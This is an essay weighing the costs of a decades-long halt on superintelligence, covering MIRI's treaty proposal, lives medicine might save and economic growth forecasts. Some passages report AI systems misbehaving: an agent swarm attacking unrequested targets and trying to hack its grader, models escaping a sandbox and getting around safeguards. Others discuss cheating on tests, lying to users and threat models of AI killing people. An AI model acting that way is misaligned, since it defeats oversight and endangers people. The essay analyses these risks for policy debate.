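# The costs of delaying advanced AI for decades

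## What a decades-long halt would stop, and what it is compared with

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want governments to enforce a halt on developing more capable AI until someone can show how to continue safely. Existing systems would stay in use. The longest proposed halts would last decades. A halt that long would delay any benefits superintelligence might bring, for instance in medicine, and leave humanity exposed to existing dangers such as nuclear war in the meantime. Supporters of a halt have generally acknowledged these drawbacks, but they accept them because they think launching superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

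### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The fear starts from how developers make AI today. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can yet look at the weights and say with certainty why the model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, base their case for a halt on these limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

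Scher and colleagues reason roughly as follows. AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, but their developers have not managed to stop them from cheating on tests or lying to users, which should be far easier than making a superhuman system safe. Once AI can do AI research, each generation may speed up the next, and AI may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. If the resulting system has goals that leave out human survival, it might kill people on purpose, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of whatever else it is doing, and nobody would get a second try. The technical problem of giving AI goals that fit human interests is called alignment, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve it in time.

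An incident in the summer of 2026 is good evidence for the early steps of that argument, that developers cannot reliably control what capable agents pursue. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry and worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet (Amodei 2026).

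Estimates of that final risk vary widely. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms humans at everything, though most put the chance lower. Their policy does not depend on the high estimates, because they argue that even 10% is intolerable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

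### The agreement MIRI drafted

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a proposed treaty that would impose a halt. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other states. Its main instrument is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. MIRI's summary adds a tighter limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the stage in which developers refine an existing model.

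These limits are well below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models when the limits were chosen. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4. Under the agreement, people could keep using the large models that exist when it takes effect, but nobody could train another model that large or larger.

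The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise let small training runs achieve what now takes large ones. It would limit work on more efficient AI chips and on new training methods that would bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence. Narrow uses would still be allowed. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among them, and the treaty's technical body could authorise specialised training runs for medical or safety purposes. Since AI built for biology could continue, the loss from a halt would not include every cure that AI might ever help to find. It would be the difference between what superintelligence could do and what these tools and existing general models can do.

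The promise that existing AI would stay available might not hold for every model. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would have to control its use as well. The longer governments wait to begin a halt, the more likely it is that some existing models will have one of these capabilities, and the public would then lose some of the AI it already has.

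The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues write that it would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, "potentially decades". Their suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. A conference would review the agreement every three years, and inspections and chip controls would be meant to keep it from eroding between reviews.

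Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that its monitoring could serve authoritarian ends, though they think uncontrolled development is more dangerous in that respect because it might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They don't estimate the size of any of these drawbacks. They say world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits for themselves when deciding how long the halt should last. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty is missing, and they repeated this in the abstract when they republished the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026.

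### Whether decades are needed, or only might be

Scher and colleagues justify a halt of decades mainly by uncertainty, since alignment may be very hard and it is difficult to know when it has been solved. They grant that a five-year pause "might reduce risk substantially", but say it might also fall short. They also distrust the shortcut of having AI do the alignment research. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones would themselves be dangerous, and researchers would need to trust the work of systems whose trustworthiness is in question. Some supporters of a long halt also want to use the time to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that more capable people can work on the problem.

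One sympathetic reader agreed that we might need to halt for decades but not that we definitely need to, and complained that the paper blurs the two claims. The complaint has some basis, since Scher and colleagues list "halting for decades" among the components they consider necessary to a successful plan, but elsewhere say only that governments should prepare for a long pause in case the work takes that long. When the MIRI Technical Governance Team announced the paper, its position was closer to the weaker claim. It said the halt "could mean decades" and that its designers should build it to last that long if necessary.

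The two claims imply different costs. A halt that is certain to last decades is certain to bring the losses of decades, while the expected loss from one that only might last that long depends on how likely each length is. Suppose a halt has an even chance of ending after 5 years or after 40. The expected wait is then 22.5 years, and much of the treaty's value lies in being able to stop at all. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* emphasizes that ability, which it calls "building the brakes", while acknowledging that delay could have costs. But the weaker claim has its own difficulty. If the halt should end as soon as alignment is solved, the speed of alignment research matters, and the same reader thought that a ban on AI research would slow it badly. Researchers learn from experiments on capable models, and a treaty that forbids new ones would leave them with fewer to study.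 Somebody else replied that safety researchers could petition the governing body for more computing power. That would help if the body granted enough of it, which is hard to know in advance.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a halt on a similar scale to MIRI's. Its first phase would use national laws and institutions to try to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence "for the next 20 years". A second phase would then build international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing. The 20-year figure is firmer than any MIRI gives, but it describes how long the controls should hold and does not show that safety work needs exactly that long.

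The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, asks for a slowdown, not strictly a halt. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But the group does not rule out a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China, and names MIRI's agreement as one of two deals worth seeking. The group thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

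### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their training in 2026, but for far shorter periods. In August, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models after one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. The company paused again in September, when a model got around safeguards and gained access to the internet. OpenAI has since said that this second pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

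Anthropic followed in November without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right for a company in a race, but the pause delays dangerous AI very little. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two or three days because research continued during the pause, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A twenty-year halt would last more than 170 times as long as Anthropic's pause and would also stop research.

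In September, Amodei called for pacing AI development, which he said explicitly did not mean halting it. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He also thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because people could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building AI if it stopped believing that safe development was possible.

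OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. So neither company was asking for a decades-long halt at the end of 2026, and the case for one still comes from outside them.

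### Compared with what

How much would be lost in a decades-long halt depends on what the halt is compared with. One natural comparison is launching superintelligence as soon as possible. Suppose the transition risk, the one-off chance that such a launch ends in catastrophe, is *p*, and the halt delays the launch by *D* years. The benefits lost are those that would have come during the delay if the early launch had gone well, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *p*) × *D* years of benefits. For a 30-year delay, that is 27 years if the risk is 10%, but only 3 years if it is 90%. People who disagree about the danger of superintelligence therefore also disagree about how much would be lost by waiting, even if they agree on what a good outcome would bring.

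A long halt is easier to justify against immediate launch than against a short pause just before launch. Suppose, for illustration, that launching at once carries a 20% risk, a two-year pause lowers it to 10%, and a thirty-year halt lowers it to 2%. The long halt then removes 18 percentage points of risk compared with immediate launch, but only 8 compared with the short pause, for 28 more years of waiting. Whether the extra wait is worth it depends on how quickly risk falls with time, and Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about that. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, does not think we are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping in the research. A short pause also needs good timing. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government waiting for the last safe moment may well miss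 it.

A halt can also be compared with never building superintelligence. A halt that eventually ends keeps the benefits within reach, but humanity must face the risk of the transition when superintelligence is launched. This comparison matters mainly because a halt with no end date might become permanent, whatever its founders intended.

Judging a halt also requires deciding whose losses count. On a simple version of the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now matter. (Philosophers use the name for a whole family of views.) The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, depending on what we do. Suppose a forty-year halt ends in a safe launch. Everyone under forty on that day was born during the halt, so the person-affecting view gives no weight to what they gain, but it fully counts the losses of those who died waiting. The impersonal view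 includes the people born during the halt and all the generations after them, so forty years of delay may seem a small matter compared with the chance of losing the entire future. Extinction is terrible on both views, but they differ on how much delay is worth accepting to make it less likely.

During a decades-long halt, people would die or stay ill who might have been healthy if superintelligence had come earlier and gone well. Economies would grow more slowly, and discoveries would come later. Each year of waiting would also add to the background risk, the cumulative danger from things such as pandemics and nuclear war, which a well-behaved superintelligence might have reduced. The halt could also fail, either by never ending or by collapsing into a hurried launch, in which case the years of waiting would have added little safety.

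## Deaths and illness that earlier superintelligence might prevent

People are dying every day of things that a superintelligence might be able to cure, and for some critics of a long halt this is its greatest cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), puts the toll of disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000 people a day. The argument from that number to the cost of a halt has four steps:

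1. About 170,000 people die each day, most of them from ageing and disease.
2. A superintelligence whose launch went well would prevent a large share of these deaths.
3. It would do so much sooner than medicine would without it.
4. So each year of delay costs lives.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill him at once, but without it he will probably die before long. The comparison is fair about the patient's own risk, but he chooses only for himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including young, healthy people who are in no hurry.

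### How many people die, and of what

The death count is the most certain part of the argument. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, and *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the figure at 63 million for 2025. The number was about 56 million in 2017, according to the BBC's *What do the people of the world die from?*, and will probably keep rising as the world's population ages. In the United Nations projections that Ritchie and Mathieu use, yearly deaths increase until they match births, which stay near 135 million a year for the next two decades and then slowly decline. Assuming 62 million deaths a year for thirty years therefore probably underestimates the total.

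Disease causes most of these deaths. According to World Health Organization estimates published in October 2026, noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer, diabetes and dementia caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000 (*Public health round-up*). Ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, killed about 9.5 million people, roughly 15% of the total, and dementia rose from the 19th most common cause of death to the fifth (Nairametrics, *Global life expectancy rebounds near pre-COVID-19 level at 73.3 years*, 2026). Terrorism, war and natural disasters together account for less than 0.5% of deaths.

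But medicine can already prevent some of these deaths. Smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks contribute to many noncommunicable diseases, and WHO is asking governments to use taxes to raise their prices by at least half by 2035. In low-income countries, communicable diseases caused less than half of all deaths for the first time in 2023. Doctors have long known how to prevent or treat many of those diseases, but patients die because they can't get the treatment. A superintelligence might help them by making medicine cheaper, but new biological knowledge alone would not. Better science could therefore prevent a smaller share of deaths than disease causes.

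The death count also leaves out most illness. Life expectancy worldwide was 73.3 years in 2023, but healthy life expectancy, which subtracts time lost to illness and disability, was 62.8. The average person therefore loses about ten years of good health. Cures for arthritis or depression would not reduce deaths much, but they would relieve a lot of suffering, and a halt would postpone that relief too.

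### What a superintelligence might cure

The best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024). It predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei called the "compressed 21st century". Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the essay, lists among the essay's predictions the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei also thought that AI could lengthen human life and help with mental illness.

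Part of his reasoning was that a very small number of researchers make the great discoveries in biology, and that the same people often make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, in which case a large supply of highly skilled AI researchers should produce many more discoveries. He was even open to the idea that AI could achieve 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he was very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year.

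The forecast is hard to check because its 5-to-10-year period begins only once powerful AI exists. The drug industry's progress in 2026, whether slow or fast, can't show whether the forecast is right about systems far more capable than today's. It is an informed guess by someone who was running an AI company when he made it.

In his main model, Bostrom makes the more ambitious assumption that superintelligence would let people reverse ageing and that everyone's chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. In today's population of 8.2 billion, that would cut deaths by about 90%, from 62 million a year to fewer than 6 million. Bostrom thinks this is conservative, since superintelligence might also reduce infections, accidents and suicides. However, he does not try to show that reversing ageing is possible, and he also considers a much more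 modest case in which people gain 20 years of life.

How much life earlier superintelligence could save depends heavily on whether ageing itself is treatable. An 85-year-old cured of heart disease may die of cancer or dementia a few years later, because the risk of all these diseases climbs steeply with age. Curing diseases one at a time would therefore postpone many deaths only briefly. If treating ageing kept a person's chance of dying at a constant 0.07% a year, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In any estimate of the lives lost to a halt, including the one below, "preventing" a death could therefore mean adding anything from a few years of life to more than a thousand.

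### What AI had done for drug development by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had sped up the search for new drugs but had not yet produced one with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As of mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, as the closest to full approval. In two phase 3 trials, the large final trials before approval, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027.

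These are strong results, but it is debatable how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and aimed at a protein that was already a known target. Its head of research says he would not call a compound that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to find both the target protein and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. Insilico took 18 months to go from identifying the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical testing, which would have taken three to four years by traditional methods, according to *AI in drug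 discovery* (Singh, 2026).

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial began in September 2026. It will follow about 320 patients in China through a year of treatment, and its main results are due around October 2029. AI seems to have saved Insilico about two years at the start of the drug's development, but patients' lungs don't respond to treatment any faster, and the trials are taking about as long as usual.

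AI could also raise the share of drugs tested that work. According to FDA figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1 trials, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3, so six or seven in every hundred that enter trials pass all three phases. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs past phase 2, compared with 29% for the whole industry. If that difference lasted and nothing else changed, about 50% more drugs would pass all three phases.

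It may not last, because the 45% comes from limited data and companies that use AI may be choosing easier targets. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that few AI drugs have reached trials and that their better results in phase 1 might not carry over to later phases. Verge Genomics' drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, failed to get beyond an early trial. Singh thinks AI has sped up the early stages of discovery but has not yet solved the problem of drugs failing in patients.

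This evidence helps show where the delays are, but we can infer little from it about how good a superintelligence would be at biology. Even an excellent molecule has to go through trials, and so far AI has done little to shorten them.

### Trials, factories and access

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. The three phases of testing take roughly two to seven of those years, based on the FDA's ranges. A therapy against ageing might need longer testing, since trials would have to show that people go on living for decades. Regulators might accept quicker evidence, such as changes in the blood, and a superintelligence might predict side effects so well that small trials would be enough. But people would have to trust its predictions first, and it is hard to guess how long that would take.

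After the trials, somebody has to make the treatment and get it to patients. Some supporters of faster AI development argue that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put an MRI scanner in every hospital, because scanners depend on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. They conclude that curing cancer or reversing ageing would require general-purpose AI that can do work throughout the economy, not just AI built for medicine. I think the example is good, but it also suggests that a superintelligence would need time to build the supporting industries before its cures reached most people.

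Bostrom says that AI just short of superintelligence wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, because trials and scaling up production take time. In his basic models, however, the death rate drops as soon as a superintelligence is successfully launched. He may think that a superintelligence would get around these obstacles much faster, and it might, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

### What medicine would keep during a halt

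Medicine would keep improving during a halt. Global life expectancy rose from 46 in 1950 to over 71 by 2015 without advanced AI. Recent progress has been slower. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, life expectancy in 2023 was still very slightly below its 2019 level, and healthy life expectancy was 0.4 years below. Deaths linked to dementia have tripled since 2000, partly because more people live long enough to get it. Much of the earlier gain came from saving children from infections, and similar progress against the diseases of old age may be harder.

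Existing and specialised AI would also keep helping. MIRI's treaty allows medical AI, so the trial of rentosertib, for instance, could continue. Zasocitinib predates today's large general-purpose models, so at least some useful drug discovery doesn't depend on them. But governments might be stricter than MIRI suggests. A model that is very good at designing treatments for viruses might also help somebody design a virus, and a government worried enough to halt general AI might well restrict such a model too.

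It is unclear how much of the benefit specialised AI could deliver. Supporters of acceleration expect systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do far less for human health than general-purpose AI agents that can replace human workers in many jobs. They add that these agents' broad abilities make them both useful and dangerous, so a halt that removes the danger would also lose some of the usefulness. I think that is right, but a halt could still preserve a good part of the usefulness.

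If superintelligence would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into a decade or less, as Amodei forecasts, then biologists working at their normal pace would make roughly 30% to 60% of the same progress during a thirty-year halt. This estimate is optimistic, since a superintelligence would presumably keep making discoveries after that. But anyone who uses the forecast to show how much harm a halt would do should also accept that a large part of the progress would happen anyway.

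### Working out the loss

If a successful launch would prevent half of all deaths, and a halt delayed the launch by 30 years, then at 62 million deaths a year the halt would result in 62 million × ½ × 30 = 930 million preventable deaths. The half is an illustrative assumption, well below Bostrom's 90%, but it could still be too high if ageing proves untreatable. The total is too low because it holds yearly deaths constant. If they rose steadily from 62 million to 90 million over the 30 years, the total would be 1.14 billion.

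The time needed to test and manufacture cures does not by itself reduce the number of lives lost to a halt. Suppose cures arrive ten years after a launch. A launch in 2030 would start saving people in 2040, and a launch in 2060 would start saving them in 2070. The lives lost to the halt are those that cures would have saved between 2040 and 2070, which is still thirty years' worth. People who die in the 2030s would die either way. The same is true if cures spread gradually, provided they spread equally fast after either launch. The loss would be smaller if the halt shortened the wait for cures after launch, for instance because governments used the time to make trials faster.

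Medical progress during the halt reduces the loss, because it saves some of the people whom superintelligence would have saved. If ordinary medicine reaches the 30% to 60% derived from Amodei's forecast at a steady pace, and saves lives in proportion to its progress, it would prevent an average of 15% to 30% of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented over the thirty years. The loss would then fall from 930 million to between about 650 and 790 million.

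A ten-year lag changes the estimate somewhat once ordinary progress is included, because the lives at stake are those of people who would die between years 10 and 40, when ordinary medicine has had longer to improve. On the same assumptions, the loss is about 465 to 700 million lives.

All these figures hold only if the early launch would have gone well. The table shows the loss multiplied by the probability that it would have, using the version without a lag.

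| Chance that an early launch goes well | No medical progress during the halt | Ordinary medicine covers 30% of the ground by year 30 | Ordinary medicine covers 60% by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 837 million | 711 million | 586 million |
| 50% | 465 million | 395 million | 326 million |
| 10% | 93 million | 79 million | 65 million |

The figures in this table depend much more on the chance of a good launch than on the progress of ordinary medicine. Even the smallest, 65 million, is about the number of people who now die each year from all causes. The table includes only deaths from waiting and omits the people an early launch would kill if it went badly.

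### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett thinks preventing such deaths and illness is a strong reason to speed AI up. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says we can predict a policy's near-term effects much better than its effects over billions of years, and that we should be deeply reluctant to impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for speculative benefits in the far future. The near-term benefits he has in mind are mainly faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

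He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in those ten years. That number is too high, since 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in ten years. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 310 million more deaths. His conclusion still holds, because one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected 82 million deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive, only about a quarter of 310 million.

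The result depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk from AI. Barnett thinks that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use. Suppose instead that a thirty-year halt would lower the risk from 20% to 2%. Since an early launch would have an 80% chance of going well, the halt would lose about 740 million lives in expectation, assuming no medical progress in the meantime. But the reduction in risk would save about 1.5 billion. Someone who accepts these estimates could agree with Barnett about medicine and still support the halt.

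Barnett also has an argument for people who are very worried about superintelligence. The scenarios in which AI kills everyone usually rely on it having extraordinary powers, such as advanced nanotechnology, and an AI with those powers could presumably also cure ageing. I find this fairly convincing as a point about what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't show that the cures would come as quickly as the catastrophe. A hostile AI could act without the clinical trials and willing patients that cures would require.

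Some critics deny that slowing research harms the people who die waiting for a cure, though those people lose just as much whatever we call it. If a scientist retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, we don't usually say that she harmed the patients who died, and the critics think a government that slows research has likewise only failed to help. One reply is that a halt would use force to stop other people from working on cures, which is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A halt does seem to involve force, but force would be easier to justify if the operation could also kill everyone outside the operating theatre, as advanced AI might.

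### Superintelligence or stagnation

Another group of critics says that arguments like Bostrom's and Barnett's offer a false choice between building superintelligence that solves our medical problems and leaving those problems unsolved. They think we can get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without building systems that are both autonomous and generally capable. They also expect these gains to build on each other, since people who are wiser and better at working together would be less likely to take bad gambles with AI later.

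Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could change his conclusions. He says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the other 45 about a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as nine and a half years are now.

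Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in several phases and at several speeds, but he doesn't estimate the chance that medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. His critics object to this omission, which matters more for a long halt than for a short pause. Bostrom says that such a medical breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, as it would be under a halt of several decades.

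Counting on a breakthrough would be risky, however. Evidence from drug development so far shows that specialised AI finds promising molecules faster, which is a long way from reversing ageing. A breakthrough would also help only the people still alive when it arrived. If an effective treatment for ageing arrived in year 20 of a thirty-year halt and did as much good as superintelligence would have, the loss would fall from 930 million lives to 620 million, nearly all of them people who had died before the treatment existed.

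## Economic growth and scientific knowledge forgone

A long halt would also postpone whatever advanced AI could add to incomes and scientific knowledge. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Forecasts of AI's effect on that rate range from leaving it almost unchanged to raising it above 30% a year.

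### How AI could raise growth

AI can do work that people now do, including research, and companies can copy software much faster than a population can grow. Long-run growth depends on new ideas, which become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a steady supply takes more and more researchers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates that 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. No human population could sustain that for long, but AI running on a growing stock of computers might be able to.

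Reinvestment could multiply both effects. Businesses can already invest their profits in new machines, but the economy runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, that limit would disappear and growth could keep accelerating.

Economists who doubt this mostly point to jobs that are hard to automate and hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these jobs weak links. A builder whose architect works instantly still has to wait for the bricklayer. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, GDP rises by a factor of

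(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs is 0.3, the value they use, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18%, but if the elasticity is 0.75, it would more than triple GDP.

These are one-off gains from automating cognitive work alone. A superintelligence would presumably also help design robots for physical work, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth becomes explosive if machines do every task. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode in Davidson and colleagues' model even while bottlenecks remain, if automation spreads fast enough.

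### Forecasts of growth with AI

The forecasts in the table differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects the estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, by Goldman Sachs and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. The survey of 69 economists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

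| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.12 percentage points a year extra for ten years | AI lowers costs on a limited set of existing tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP 7% higher after ten years | Businesses adopt AI widely |
| Jones and Tonetti, first version | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines keep improving at their historical pace |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progresses rapidly | 3.5% a year in 2050 | AI becomes extremely capable but spreads slowly |
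| Jones and Tonetti, second version | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more by the end of the decade | AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion |

The low estimates may be too low for anything like superintelligence. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes existing estimates as generally conservative, because they rely on historical data in which AI is grouped with ordinary information technology.

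The survey is harder to dismiss, because the economists considered very capable AI. In its rapid scenario, AI in 2030 performs at the level of highly competent chief executives, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this a 14% chance, and even then their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but don't explain very well why growth would still be so modest twenty years after machines could do nearly everything.

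Aschenbrenner's forecast has the opposite problem, because it requires most of the weak links to disappear within a few years. Some of the surveyed economists noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, a commentary on Jones's paper of the same name, Tom Houlden cites a more cautious forecast from 2021 by Tom Davidson, who gave a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year for at least ten years at some point before 2100.

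### Thirty years of compounding

Over thirty years, income grows by a factor of 1.8 at 2% a year and 17.4 at 10%. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so it would reach about $154,000 at the slower rate and almost $1.5 million at the faster one. If an early, successful launch of advanced AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, a thirty-year halt would leave people with about a tenth of the income they would otherwise have had.

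They would get the rest later. If growth jumped to 10% when the halt ended, incomes would reach $1.5 million about 24 years after that. The delay in reaching that level would be shorter than the halt because the economy would have kept growing during the halt.

The loss is far smaller under more modest forecasts. If AI would have raised growth only to 3.5%, the halt would leave incomes 35% lower after thirty years. In the first version of Jones and Tonetti's model, AI raises incomes to 13% above their previous trend by 2060, so a halt that kept the economy on that trend would lower income that year by about 12%.

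Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones to argue that AI will add little to growth at first, however fast its capabilities improve. Jones also thinks weak links may bring the risks sooner while delaying the benefits, since an attacker who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. If he is right, a pause of a few years would give up little income and might avoid considerable danger, but a halt of several decades would last into the period when he expects the large gains.

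### How much risk is higher income worth?

People gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A tenfold difference in income is therefore a weaker argument against waiting than it sounds. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones examines how diminishing marginal utility affects the extinction risk a society should accept for the sake of growth.

In "The A.I. Dilemma", Charles Jones models a planner who cares about everyone's expected wellbeing and chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so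 a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them.

How quickly the value of life rises depends on γ, which measures how sharply marginal utility falls as consumption grows. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, and the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before it reaches 10, the level at which the planner stops the AI. She therefore runs it for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, she stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, she accepts about a 2% chance of extinction.

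These results are very sensitive to the annual risk, and Jones says he made up the values he uses for it. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1.

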